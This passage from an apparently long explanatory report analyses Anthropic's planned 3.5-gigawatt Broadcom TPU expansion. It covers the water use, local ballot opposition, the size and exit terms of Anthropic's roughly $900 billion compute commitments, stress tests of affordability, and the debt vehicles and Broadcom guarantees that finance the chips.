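There is no public estimate of how much water the 3.5 gigawatts will use. The amount will depend mainly on the cooling system. Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which can be removed by evaporating water. Each litre carries off about 0.68 kilowatt-hours, so removing all the heat from 30.7 terawatt-hours a year this way would take around 45 billion litres, or 125 million litres a day, about as much as 110,000 American households use.

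The true figure should be well below that ceiling. Many new data centres recirculate the same liquid past the chips and cool it with outside air, which uses little water but more electricity for fans and chillers. Anthropic promised "water-efficient cooling technologies" but gave no limit in litres. Power plants that make steam also need water for cooling, so a site that uses little water itself can still increase consumption elsewhere.

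NRDC's *Responsible Data Center Development* (2026), a fact sheet from an American environmental group, lists worse water shortages and higher water bills among the dangers of unrestricted construction. The risk depends heavily on location, since the same data centre could be a minor water user beside the Great Lakes but a serious burden in a dry part of Texas.

### Will local opposition stop the sites?

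On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), which quoted CNBC. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* that the industry lost 40 of them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota. Voters were worried about electricity costs, land use and local control, according to Betz (2026) in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, also found anger over pollution and noted that Black environmental organisers had been fighting such projects for years.

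These votes bind only the places that held them, and towns where people already oppose a project are more likely to hold a vote. They still matter for the Broadcom portion, because about 2.7 of its 3.5 gigawatts have no known site. Developers may have to search longer, offer more to host communities or choose remote sites with weaker grid connections.

State policy could have a larger effect. Ruddock reported that before the election, Gina Hinojosa, now Texas's governor-elect, urged the outgoing governor to impose a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. James Talarico, who won a US Senate seat, wants to end the sales-tax exemption, but the state legislature would decide that. A moratorium would probably harm sites that still need permits more than those under construction, though this would depend on its wording.

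One argument for data centres is that they pay property tax but put few vehicles on the roads, so a small county can collect far more from them than it spends on serving them. Crosby said that some of the towns he deals with had seen no comparable investment since the railways arrived. He counted 600 full-time jobs at one of his campuses and about four times as many outside it, in work such as maintaining generators and air conditioning. Anthropic's plans look less generous on jobs. It expects 800 permanent jobs from its $50 billion programme, or one for every $62.5 million.

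Grid operators and utilities also have a reason to welcome large customers. Lines and substations cost much the same however much electricity flows through them, so a new customer can help pay for existing equipment. For example, a utility with $400 million in yearly grid costs and ten terawatt-hours of yearly sales has an average grid cost of $40 per megawatt-hour. If a data centre adds five terawatt-hours and $100 million in costs, the average falls to about $33. If it adds $300 million, the average rises to about $47. The data centre lowers other customers' bills only if it brings in more money than it costs to serve, which in this example means adding less than $200 million in costs.

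Crosby accepted that all local concerns, including those about noise and light, are legitimate and deserve an answer. He also said that some developers are inexperienced and that towns should demand more of them, such as sound studies and a minimum distance from homes. Clements replied that small towns often lack the staff and money to negotiate on equal terms. She gave the example of Hayden, Colorado, which is losing its coal plant and needs a new industry but still doesn't want data centres.

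## What has Anthropic promised to pay, and can it afford it?

Anthropic has contracted to pay about $900.9 billion between now and 2045, mostly for computing. This includes a five-year, $125.2 billion lease of TPU hardware, probably the contract for the Broadcom portion. Anthropic already has enough money for the bills due by September 2027, even if its sales stop growing. After that, the bills average about $117 billion a year through 2030. To pay them without drawing on its savings, Anthropic would need revenue at least two-thirds higher than in October 2026.

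### How do the sums fit together?

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment, Global Data Center Hub reported. Other companies buy most of the chips and buildings, and Anthropic commits to paying them for years afterwards. In the prospectus it adds up these commitments in several ways, so press reports have given very different totals. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counted at least $475 billion for cloud computing and as much as $750 billion with chip leases. The main sums are:

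| Sum | Amount | Date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU equipment lease | $125.2 billion | October 2026 | Five years' rent for TPU hardware |
| Minimum to Google | $121.3 billion | 2 November 2026 | Google's cloud, April 2026 to July 2033 |
| Leases not yet begun | $321.4 billion | 30 June 2026 | Leases that start between 2026 and 2028 |
| Other purchase commitments | $265.6 billion | 30 June 2026 | Fixed or minimum payments over one to 20 years |
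| Later additions | about $245 billion | July to October 2026 | New and amended contracts |
| **Latest total** | **$900.9 billion** | 10 November 2026 | All purchases and leases |

The larger sums already include the equipment lease and the Google minimum, which are each single contracts. The equipment lease was probably among the leases that had not begun in June, since deliveries for the expansion start in 2027. Anthropic signed the Google contract in March and amended it up to October, so part of that minimum was probably among the purchase commitments in June and the rest was probably added later. Adding every row except the total counts both contracts twice and gives about $1,079 billion, nearly $180 billion too much.

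Leaving out the two single contracts gives $832 billion, which is $69 billion too low. The June figures include bills that Anthropic has since paid, and none of these sums covers contracts it signed after the October filing. An amendment raised the Google minimum from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion within one week, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Counting the amended contract as a new one would add $121.3 billion to the total instead of $6.8 billion.

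Anthropic's own total is therefore the safest to use. It was $895.4 billion in the first amendment to the prospectus, on 2 November, and $900.9 billion in the second, on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). A third amendment a week later may have changed it slightly. The payments are spread unevenly:

| Period | Amount due | Average per year |
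|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | about $449 billion | $30 billion |

The payments behind the last average probably decline steeply over time. Five-year chip leases that start in 2027 or 2028 run into the early 2030s, and only contracts for buildings and power are likely to last until the 2040s.

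Anthropic may never have to pay some of the $895.4 billion, because $213.8 billion of it is in contracts that are conditional or can be terminated. Without those contracts, the total is around $682 billion. The total also excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic estimates it will pay under agreements without a fixed price, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). Most of this appears to be for additional TPU capacity. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reported an estimate of $125 billion to $150 billion for TPUs that Google and other providers will deliver between 2028 and 2031. The final price depends on how much they deliver and on what terms.

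### What is take-or-pay, and how can Anthropic get out?

Under a take-or-pay contract, the buyer pays for what it uses or an agreed minimum, whichever is larger. If Anthropic used only $100 billion of Google's cloud by July 2033, it would owe Google another $21.3 billion to reach the minimum, subject to some adjustments. Sean calculated that the minimum averages about $16.5 billion a year over the contract.

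Suppliers want these terms because they have to build long before they get paid. A cloud company that fills a hall with TPUs for one customer can't easily recover the cost if that customer changes its mind. In return for the minimum, the customer gets capacity that a rival can't outbid it for, usually at a lower price. Anthropic's ways out are limited:

| Supplier | Commitment | How Anthropic can leave |
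|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion by July 2033 | If Google seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the problem |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion by April 2036 | If Amazon does the same |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion by mid-2033 | If Microsoft does the same, or for any block of capacity it fails to deliver |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in January and March 2027 |
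| Broadcom | $125.2 billion over five years | No public exit |

Anthropic owes all three cloud minimums even if it uses less than expected. Its most useful way to cut its commitments is to end the SpaceX contracts. Zinner reported that they will cost about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. If Anthropic gave notice as soon as it could, the contracts would end around the end of June 2027, after it had paid about $22 billion from December onward. It would save well over half of the $120.5 billion. But SpaceX can end the contracts on the same terms, so Anthropic can't count on keeping the capacity.

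Late deliveries by a cloud company also postpone the bills. Anthropic has less of this protection when it leases chips and buildings separately.

As Zinner pointed out, a minimum gives the supplier a right to payment but doesn't guarantee that Anthropic will have the money. If Anthropic were close to failing, its suppliers might accept less than the minimum rather than push it into bankruptcy.

### What will the 3.5 gigawatts cost?

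If the equipment lease covers exactly the Broadcom portion, the sums are simple:

$125.2 billion ÷ 5 years ≈ $25 billion a year

$125.2 billion ÷ 3.5 gigawatts ≈ $35.8 billion per gigawatt

The lease covers only the hardware, since Anthropic arranges the buildings and electricity separately. No public source confirms that the lease is for the 3.5 gigawatts, so the best remaining test is whether its price is consistent with that much capacity.

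The closest comparison is the gigawatt of TPUs due in 2026, which investors are financing with $34.5 billion of debt, according to Epoch AI. The total rent can't be compared directly with that debt, because rent also has to cover interest. At 6% a year, roughly what those lenders charge, five yearly payments of $7.15 billion per gigawatt would repay a loan of about $30 billion. The table shows the same calculation for other amounts of capacity the lease might cover.

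| If the $125.2 billion lease covers | Rent per gigawatt over five years | Hardware cost per gigawatt that the rent would repay |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 GW, the Broadcom portion | $35.8 billion | $30 billion |
| 4.5 GW, with the gigawatt for 2026 added | $27.8 billion | $23 billion |
| 5 GW, Broadcom's later figure for 2027 | $25.0 billion | $21 billion |

Of the possible sizes, 3.5 gigawatts brings the lease's price per gigawatt closest to that of the first gigawatt. But Anthropic's 2026 orders from Broadcom came to only $21 billion for one gigawatt, and at that price the lease would cover almost exactly five gigawatts. It is unclear why lenders are providing $34.5 billion for hardware that Anthropic ordered for $21 billion. The loan may also pay for memory, networking and host computers that Broadcom doesn't sell, or it may cover somewhat more than a gigawatt. The lease is therefore probably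 for between 3.5 and five gigawatts, but the price alone isn't enough to determine the exact size.

The calculation assumes that the rent repays the whole cost of the hardware. If the chips' owner expects to sell or rent them again after five years, it can charge Anthropic less, and the true cost per gigawatt is higher than the table shows. Stacy Rasgon's estimate of $11 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt covers only what Broadcom earns from its chips, so it doesn't contradict these figures.

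The buildings cost less than the chips. Construction loans for the five Fluidstack sites come to $10.6 billion per gigawatt, based on Epoch AI's figures. Anthropic's lease of the Kentucky campus, at $19 billion for 401 megawatts over 20 years, costs about $2.4 billion per gigawatt a year. At that rate, rent for 3.5 gigawatts would be $8.3 billion a year. Electricity would add $2.1 billion a year, assuming 30.7 terawatt-hours at $70 per megawatt-hour.

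| Yearly cost of 3.5 GW | Amount |
|---|---|
| Chip hardware | $25.0 billion |
| Buildings | $8.3 billion |
| Electricity | $2.1 billion |
| **Total** | **about $35.5 billion** |

Over five years, this comes to around $51 billion per gigawatt, excluding staff, repairs and spare parts. SemiAnalysis estimated that the TPUs Anthropic agreed to rent from Google Cloud in 2025 would cost $60 billion to $70 billion per gigawatt, with everything included. If that rental also lasts about five years, leasing through Broadcom should be 15% to 28% cheaper. That supports Anthropic's claim that its direct approach saves money in the long run, though Anthropic also takes on the risk of delays and idle chips that Google would otherwise carry.

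### Why did Anthropic want so much?

When Anthropic announced the April 2026 agreement, its run-rate revenue had just passed $30 billion. If the lease matches the agreement, the yearly rent of $25 billion was more than 80% of that revenue. By the end of October, run-rate revenue had reached about $81 billion (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*), and the same rent was 31% of it. This growth made a commitment that had looked reckless in April look manageable before any of the new chips had arrived.

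Run-rate revenue has grown unevenly. It more than tripled from $9 billion in the first three months of the year. It had passed $47 billion by May, according to Epoch AI, then took about four months to reach $71 billion. In October it rose by 14%.

Run-rate revenue is a generous measure. Anthropic multiplies its usage fees for the last 28 days by 13, then adds a month of subscription fees multiplied by 12. One busy month can raise the figure a lot, and it may include usage by customers that Anthropic later finds to be breaking its rules. Revenue under standard accounting rules was $17.0 billion in the third quarter, or $68 billion a year. That is below the run rate mostly because it averages over July, August and September, when sales were lower. Ehsan noted Anthropic's warning that run-rate growth will slow, possibly sharply.

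Krishna Rao gave two reasons for the agreement in April, CRN reported. He wanted capacity for Anthropic's customers, and he wanted Claude to "define the frontier of AI development". The complaints about usage limits show that customers were short of capacity. But Anthropic used most of its computing for research, Downing reported. Kahn put the cost of serving customers in the first half of 2026 at $2.4 billion, or 27% of the $8.9 billion total.

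Kahn also put research computing and infrastructure at $9.7 billion, which can't be right if the total was $8.9 billion. The $9.7 billion may be Anthropic's whole research budget, including salaries. Research computing can have cost at most $6.5 billion, which is the total minus the $2.4 billion.

Anthropic's cost of serving customers rose by 135% in a year, while its revenue rose by about 1,300%. By these figures, it spent about 88 cents on serving customers for each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2025, and only 15 cents a year later. This is a strong reason to want more chips, because when customers are waiting, Anthropic can earn several dollars of revenue for every extra dollar it spends on serving them.

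Using a large share of its compute for research also gives Anthropic some flexibility. If demand surges, it can move chips from experiments to customers within its existing budget. Researchers can use chips left idle when demand falls, but this brings in no money. Cutting research wouldn't save much either, because Anthropic's contracts are take-or-pay.

### How large is the computing bill compared with revenue?

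Zinner reported that Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2025. For the whole year, this spending was 160% of revenue. It fell to 55% in the first half of 2026 because Anthropic had fixed many of its computing costs in advance and its revenue then grew far more than it had planned. The quarterly figures are more uneven. The figures below for the first two quarters are derived from the half-year total and Sean's third-quarter figures.

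| 2026 | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | about $3.3 billion | 70% |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | about $5.6 billion | 48% |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 58% |

The setback in the third quarter came from capacity that Anthropic rented at short notice. Its revenue grew by 47% from the second quarter, after growing by 144% the quarter before, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Its computing bill grew by 77%, and an operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss of $567 million. The loss also includes $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations to charity.

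To keep the ratio at 58%, the Broadcom portion would have to support about $61 billion of new revenue a year, three-quarters of what Anthropic was earning in October. Not all of that revenue has to come from answers generated on the new TPUs, because research done on them might improve Claude and raise sales elsewhere.

### Can Anthropic afford it?

Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. In November it listed its shares on Nasdaq. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that the sale of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each had closed. Anthropic received about $91.6 billion, and existing shareholders received the rest.

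Some reports put Anthropic's part at about $79 billion, based on the 956 million shares that Anthropic (2026) planned to sell when it set the price two days earlier. The banks then used their option to buy 147 million more. Anthropic also sold $26.0 billion of shares privately at the same price, bringing the two sales to $119.5 billion, including the shareholders' part, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). The private buyers received non-voting shares. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of these shares as mainly strategic business partners, so some of the money may have come from companies that Anthropic pays for computing.

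The two sales brought Anthropic's savings to about $250 billion, before fees and any spending since September. Its adjusted operating profit for the third quarter, which leaves out share-based pay and the donation charges, was $2.5 billion. That implies about $4.6 billion of non-computing costs in the quarter, or $18.5 billion a year.

The test below follows three paths for revenue until the end of 2030, with the bills from the $900.9 billion total:

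- **Growth:** Revenue doubles over the first year, from $81 billion, and then grows by 25% a year. Other costs stay at 27% of revenue.
- **Plateau:** Revenue and other costs both stay where they are.
- **Fall:** Revenue halves at once and doesn't recover. Other costs stay where they are.

| | Growth | Plateau | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, October 2026 to September 2027 | $117 billion | $81 billion | $40 billion |
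| Bills as a share of revenue | 60% | 87% | 175% |
| Yearly revenue, October 2027 to 2030 | $238 billion | $81 billion | $40 billion |
| Bills as a share of revenue | 49% | 145% | 289% |
| Savings at the end of 2030 | about $445 billion | about $64 billion | used up by late 2029 |

Revenue takes a year to double on this growth path, compared with less than six months at October's rate. Even with the slower growth, the existing commitments would take up only slightly more of Anthropic's revenue in the first year than computing did in the third quarter (60% against 58%), and less after that. Anthropic would not end up with $445 billion, because it would buy more computing to serve its new customers, but it could clearly pay for the Broadcom portion.

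On the plateau path, Anthropic would survive but lose most of its savings. The shortfall would be only about $8 billion in the first year, but from October 2027 it would lose around $55 billion a year. If it had raised only the $79 billion, it would finish 2030 with about $25 billion rather than $64 billion. The $150 billion or more that Anthropic leaves out of its total could use up the rest, depending on how much of it falls due before 2031. But Anthropic could end the SpaceX contracts, and with flat sales it would have little need for all that capacity.

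On the fall path, Anthropic would face a shortfall of about $95 billion, even though it would start with more money than almost any company has ever raised. Cutting its other costs in half would save only $9 billion a year. The crisis would probably come before the money ran out. KSL reported that a default could make much of the equipment lease due at once and could also limit Anthropic's use of Broadcom's loan to pay for it. Halfway through the lease, the remaining rent would be about $63 billion.

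This test simplifies a lot. It leaves out taxes, interest and new borrowing, and it spreads the bills evenly within each period, though they will probably rise as hardware arrives. Construction delays would push some bills into later years. The test also assumes that Anthropic makes no new commitments, which is unlikely on the growth path. Still, small changes to these assumptions wouldn't alter the broad result that Anthropic can afford a year or two of disappointing sales, but not several years of sales at half their present level.

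### Did Anthropic buy too much?

The best argument that Anthropic has promised too much is that its costs are fixed for years ahead, while most of its customers pay by usage and can use less, or leave, with little or no notice. Usage-based fees from businesses made up about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Kahn. Anthropic acknowledged in the prospectus that it must grow its customer base and "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

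Anthropic has been offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with fixed minimums. As of June 2026, customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future payments. That would cover only 15% of Anthropic's bills for the year to September 2027, and about 1% of the total it has promised to pay.

Anthropic's recent growth could reverse. The company depends less on any one customer now, because more than 11,900 had each paid it at least $100,000 over a year by September, up from about 950 a year earlier. But Rijo reported that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much as before, which means much of the growth came from existing customers using Claude more. They could cut back just as easily if a competitor offered something similar for less. Price cuts and discounts already reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and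 third quarters, Nolan reported.

Cheaper computing could also make the lease look expensive. Google releases a more efficient TPU about once a year, so by 2030 Anthropic could be paying 2027 prices for chips three generations old while its competitors rent newer ones. Anthropic could still use the old chips, but customers would pay less for the chips' output.

### Or too little?

Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that it had underestimated its compute needs in the past and had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute", Global Data Center Hub reported. A company selling shares has a reason to emphasize excess demand, but the third-quarter accounts support the claim.

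Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term capacity that quarter, just over half of its computing bill. It wrote that this capacity "currently costs significantly more than comparable compute procured under our multi-year commitments", according to Rijo, but didn't say how much more. A premium of just 13% would have added about $575 million, slightly more than the whole operating loss. If the premium was 30%, Anthropic could have saved about $1.15 billion in three months by ordering earlier.

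Anthropic probably lost far more in sales by turning away or limiting customers than it saved on chips, because serving customers costs it only about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. It might therefore reasonably buy more capacity than it expects to need, since unused chips would cost it much less than the sales it would lose by having too few. The comparison changes if overbuying is big enough to threaten the company, because bankruptcy would cost more than the lost sales.

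Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at a conference in December 2025 that Anthropic must order computing power years in advance, without knowing what its sales will be by then. If it buys too little, it loses customers to competitors, and if it buys too much, it may not be able to pay. According to EconoTimes, he said Anthropic plans for growth near the 10th percentile, a level it expects to beat nine times out of ten.

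The evidence so far suggests that Anthropic bought too little computing for 2026. It doesn't show that Anthropic has bought the right amount for 2028, when far more computing may be available and customers may have more choice. Its commitments have grown about as fast as its sales. At the end of 2025 it had at most $105 billion of purchase commitments and leases that had not yet begun, around 12 times its run-rate revenue, and by November 2026 the total was around 11 times that revenue.

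The plateau path is a fair test of Amodei's rule, since a company that has grown ninefold in ten months would presumably consider zero growth a very poor result. Anthropic passes the test with $64 billion left, most of it from the November share sales. When Amodei described the rule, Anthropic had not yet raised that money or signed most of its current commitments.

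## Who lends the money for the chips, and who loses if the plan fails?

Banks and investment firms lend most of the money, through separate companies that buy the chips and rent them to Anthropic. Two of these companies had arranged $98 billion of financing by October 2026, including $63 billion for chips due from 2027. Broadcom has also agreed to accept debt instead of cash for up to $42 billion of Anthropic's rent. If Anthropic stopped paying, its shareholders and the junior lenders would lose first, and Broadcom has promised to absorb much of the remaining loss.

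### Paying rent with debt

Under the agreement of 31 March 2026, Anthropic can pay the quarterly fees on its equipment lease by giving Broadcom convertible notes, which are formal promises to repay a debt. If $6 billion of rent is due, for example, Anthropic can give Broadcom a $6 billion note and keep its cash. Rijo found that the contract doesn't allow Broadcom to pay out any of the $42 billion in cash, so Anthropic can't use the notes to pay for salaries, electricity or other suppliers.

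The interest rate is 9% a year on notes issued in normal conditions and 13% on notes issued in what the contract calls a Breach Period. Anthropic doesn't pay the interest in cash either, because Broadcom adds it to the debt every quarter. At 9% a year the debt grows by 2.25% a quarter, so after five years a $1 billion note becomes:

$1 billion × 1.0225²⁰ ≈ $1.56 billion

The final debt depends on how long a note runs:

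| Years until repayment | $1 billion at 9% | $1 billion at 13% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $1.31 billion | $1.47 billion |
| 5 | $1.56 billion | $1.90 billion |
| 7 | $1.86 billion | $2.45 billion |

The $42 billion is about a third of what Anthropic owes on the lease. At the lease's average rent of $6.3 billion a quarter, it would cover less than seven quarters. If Anthropic used notes for all its rent from the start and repaid nothing until the five years ended, it would owe Broadcom about $60 billion.

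That is expensive borrowing, since the lenders who paid for Anthropic's first gigawatt of TPUs charge roughly 6%. Anthropic also has around $250 billion in savings after its share sales, so it has little reason to issue notes unless cash becomes tight. The agreement would have been worth more to Anthropic in March, before the share sales and most of the year's revenue growth.

"Convertible" means that the holder can exchange the debt for Anthropic shares at a set price. Several of the conversion prices are blacked out in the published contract, so this example assumes a price of $83, the same as in the November share sale. At that price, a $1 billion note that had grown to $1.56 billion would convert into about 18.8 million shares. If the shares were trading at $150, they would be worth $2.8 billion and Broadcom would convert. At $40, they would be worth only $0.75 billion and Broadcom would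 rather be repaid. If Broadcom converted, Anthropic's existing shareholders would own a smaller part of the company.

Broadcom also has some protection if Anthropic runs into trouble. The cash that Anthropic deposited in April 2026 is in a restricted account, KSL reported, and Anthropic may have to add more in certain circumstances. Anthropic still owns the restricted cash but can't spend it freely. The amount of protection depends on the size of the deposit, since $1 billion would cover about two weeks of rent and $25 billion would cover a year.

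The notes would help less in a crisis, because a default that makes much of the lease due at once could also restrict Anthropic's use of them. But the contract sets a 13% rate for notes issued during a breach, so some breaches must still allow new notes. Probably a minor breach makes the notes more expensive and a serious default prevents new ones from being issued. Anthropic could therefore use them to get through a weak year it saw coming, but it couldn't rely on them after missing a large payment.

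Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that it didn't expect to sell any notes before its share sale. Neither company has announced a note sale since the share sale closed on 20 November. If the lease covers only hardware that arrives from 2027, there may not yet be any rent to pay with money from the notes.

### Borrowing through a separate company

The second source of money is the special-purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to borrow money, buy chips and rent them out. Its lenders have a claim on the chips and the rent, so they can assess one set of machines and one tenant without lending to Anthropic as a whole.

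Investors supply the money for a financing vehicle, and some of it probably comes from ordinary people's insurance premiums and retirement savings. Blackstone took part in the first deal through its credit and insurance business, and Apollo owns Athene, a large provider of retirement products.

The vehicle spends the dollar on hardware, and Broadcom makes a large profit on whatever part it receives. In its June quarterly report, Broadcom disclosed that it spent about 30 cents of each dollar of semiconductor revenue on making the products and eight cents on research, sales and administration. The other 62 cents were operating profit, before share-based pay and some other costs. Its AI chips probably earn less than that average, because they contain a growing share of memory, which has been reducing its margins.

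Anthropic then rents the hardware. At 6% interest, the vehicle needs about 5.8 cents of rent a quarter for each dollar it borrowed. Over 20 quarters that adds up to $1.16, which repays the dollar plus 16 cents of interest. Anthropic pays the rent with revenue from customers, or with its shareholders' money if sales fall short.

According to Smalera, the parties intended the first of these deals to be off balance sheet, meaning the vehicle's debt wouldn't appear as Anthropic's own borrowing. But US accounting rules make companies record most long leases as liabilities once they begin, and in its prospectus Anthropic disclosed the leases that hadn't begun. An investor who looked only at Anthropic's loans would still miss most of what it owes for chips.

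### What are the terms of the two deals?

Before the first deal closed, press reports put it at about $36 billion, split into $6 billion of A1 notes, $25 billion of A2 notes and $4.5 billion of B notes. The A notes were senior debt, which the vehicle repays first if money runs short, and Broadcom supported only those. The B notes were junior, so their holders would take losses earlier and presumably earn more interest.

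Apollo (2026) announced on 9 June that the final size of the financing was $35 billion. Apollo led the deal in partnership with Blackstone, and it was the first under Broadcom's 20-gigawatt financing platform. The money was for the gigawatt due in 2026, not for the later expansion.

By August Broadcom was looking for much more. *Broadcom seeks $60bn of debt for Anthropic's chips* (Dina, 2026) reported that it was in talks with Apollo and Blackstone to raise more than $60 billion for Anthropic and other customers. Broadcom announced a $63 billion deal on 26 October in *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026). Its size suggests that it resulted from the August talks, but Apollo isn't among the named partners and the deal is for Anthropic alone.

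| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $35 billion | $63 billion |
| Hardware | Racks for over 1 GW, from mid-2026 | Broadcom chips and networking, from 2027 |
| Main financial firms | Apollo and Blackstone | Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone |
| Senior debt | About $31 billion in early reports | About $43.5 billion |
| Junior debt | About $4.5 billion in early reports | About $19.5 billion |
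| Broadcom's support | Up to $29 billion | Equal to the senior debt |

The senior figure for October comes from KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*, and the junior figure is the remainder. The three banks are arranging the senior part. Blackstone is the only firm committed to the junior part so far, though the wording doesn't rule out others joining.

The October deal is the clearest public link between a sum of money and the 3.5 gigawatts. Broadcom described it as part of the "strategic compute capacity agreement" it had already announced, with deliveries from 2027, which matches the April 2026 agreement. Broadcom didn't give a gigawatt figure, so the link is an inference.

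The $63 billion could pay for about half of the Broadcom portion or all of it, depending on what the vehicle is buying. Racks in the June deal cost no more than $35 billion per gigawatt. At that price, $63 billion would cover 1.8 gigawatts, about half of the Broadcom portion. But the October announcement mentions only Broadcom's accelerators and networking. Stacy Rasgon estimates that what Broadcom sells costs $11 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt, so the same money would cover more than five gigawatts, but someone else would have to pay for the host computers, their memory and the assembly.

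The rent suggests that more borrowing will follow. The equipment lease comes to about $25 billion a year, but at 6%, the October vehicle would need only $14.7 billion a year from Anthropic. Another vehicle may finance the rest of the lease, or the lease may also cover the June hardware.

### What exactly has Broadcom promised?

Under the June promise, Broadcom must cover what Anthropic owes over the five-year lease terms if Anthropic doesn't pay its rent. Broadcom's exposure grows as racks go into service and shrinks with each payment Anthropic makes, and it can never exceed $29 billion. After a default, Broadcom could take over the lease or sell the racks to reduce its loss.

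In October Broadcom used a different term, "residual value support", which normally means a promise to cover part of the loss if used equipment sells for less than the lenders assumed. *브로드컴, 앤트로픽 AI칩 구매에 630억달러 조달 지원* (황, 2026), a Korean news report, says that the conditions for payment and the amount Broadcom has at risk are not public. The October support could be as strong as the June promise, or could apply only after the lenders have sold the chips.

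Broadcom's promises cover a smaller share of the second deal. Its maximum exposure was 83% of the financing in June and 69% in October, and the amount it doesn't back rose from about $6 billion to $19.5 billion. The comparison is imperfect because the June figure is a cap on unpaid rent and the October figure is an amount of debt. Still, investors seem to have accepted more risk that Anthropic won't pay, presumably for a higher return.

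### Do the notes and the vehicles connect?

Both arrangements start from leases between Broadcom and Anthropic. In June, Broadcom transferred its agreements to buy racks, and the leases that went with them, to an investor partner. Since then, Anthropic has owed its rent to the partner's investment vehicle, whose lenders expect to be paid in cash.

This creates a problem for the notes, because the vehicle can't pay its lenders' interest with a note from Anthropic. Broadcom, or a financing partner it chooses, could pay the vehicle in cash and keep the note. Or the notes might apply only to hardware that Broadcom still owns. Neither Rijo's account of the contract nor the October announcement makes clear which arrangement applies.

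The first arrangement would be much riskier for Broadcom. It would have to find up to $42 billion in cash when Anthropic preferred not to pay, while also guaranteeing most of the debt on the same chips. Under the second arrangement, Broadcom would only wait longer for rent on machines it had already built.

### Who loses if Anthropic stops paying?

Suppose the October vehicle buys all its hardware at once, Anthropic pays rent for two years and then stops. At 6% interest, the vehicle would still owe about $40 billion. If both parts of the debt had shrunk at the same rate, $27.6 billion of that would be senior and $12.4 billion junior. The lenders take back the chips and sell them:

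| Chips sell for | Money raised | Junior lenders lose | Broadcom pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the original price | $37.8 billion | $2.2 billion | nothing |
| 40% | $25.2 billion | $12.4 billion | $2.4 billion |
| 20% | $12.6 billion | $12.4 billion | $15.0 billion |

The senior lenders lose nothing in any row of the table if Broadcom's support covers their whole shortfall and Broadcom can pay. That protection is why banks can lend so much against equipment that loses value quickly. The table leaves out anything the lenders could recover from Anthropic. They would have a claim for the unpaid rent, but many suppliers would also have claims on Anthropic.

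Anthropic's shareholders would already have lost money by then, because the company would be worth far less if it couldn't pay for its chips. Landlords would lose a tenant, and power suppliers would lose a customer. If Fluidstack also failed, Google would have to pay some of the rent at Fluidstack's sites.

TPUs could fetch a low price in a forced sale. They need Google's software, and few companies know how to program them well. Google would be the natural buyer, and with little competition it could offer less. Nvidia's chips have many more potential users, so lenders should expect to recover less on TPUs than on Nvidia chips of the same age.

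If the plan fails, Broadcom could lose in three ways. It would have to support the vehicles' debt, any notes it held would be hard to collect, and it would lose its largest customer for custom AI chips. On 3 May 2026 it also had $128.1 billion of purchase commitments to suppliers that it couldn't cancel, mostly for inventory and nearly all due in its 2027 and 2028 fiscal years. Not all of these commitments are for TPUs, but Broadcom would still have a lot of parts and fewer buyers for them.

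Broadcom could have to pay at most $72.5 billion on the two vehicles, more than the $66.7 billion it had borrowed for its own business in May. Broadcom (2026) reported free cash flow of $13.7 billion for the quarter that ended on 2 August, so paying the maximum would take a little over five such quarters. The actual bill would almost certainly be lower, because the two exposures shouldn't peak together and the chips would be worth something.

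But those quarters came during a boom. The most likely reason for Anthropic to stop paying is a sharp fall in demand for AI, which would also reduce the price of used chips and Broadcom's sales to other customers. Broadcom would then face its largest guarantee payments when its earnings were lowest. It could absorb a default much more easily if Anthropic's own mistakes were the cause, since OpenAI, Google or another company might want to take over the capacity.

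Credit rating companies have been fairly unconcerned so far. S&P called the June backstop a "debt-like obligation" but expected only a "modestly negative impact" on Broadcom's credit, according to Newsquawk, citing The Information. The same report estimated that the full 20-gigawatt plan could lead to guarantees on deals worth $700 billion, but said the backstop itself was very limited. Moody's considers Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies, but warned that the risk would grow if it did several such deals in a short time. The first two came less than five months apart.

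### How long do AI chips keep their value?

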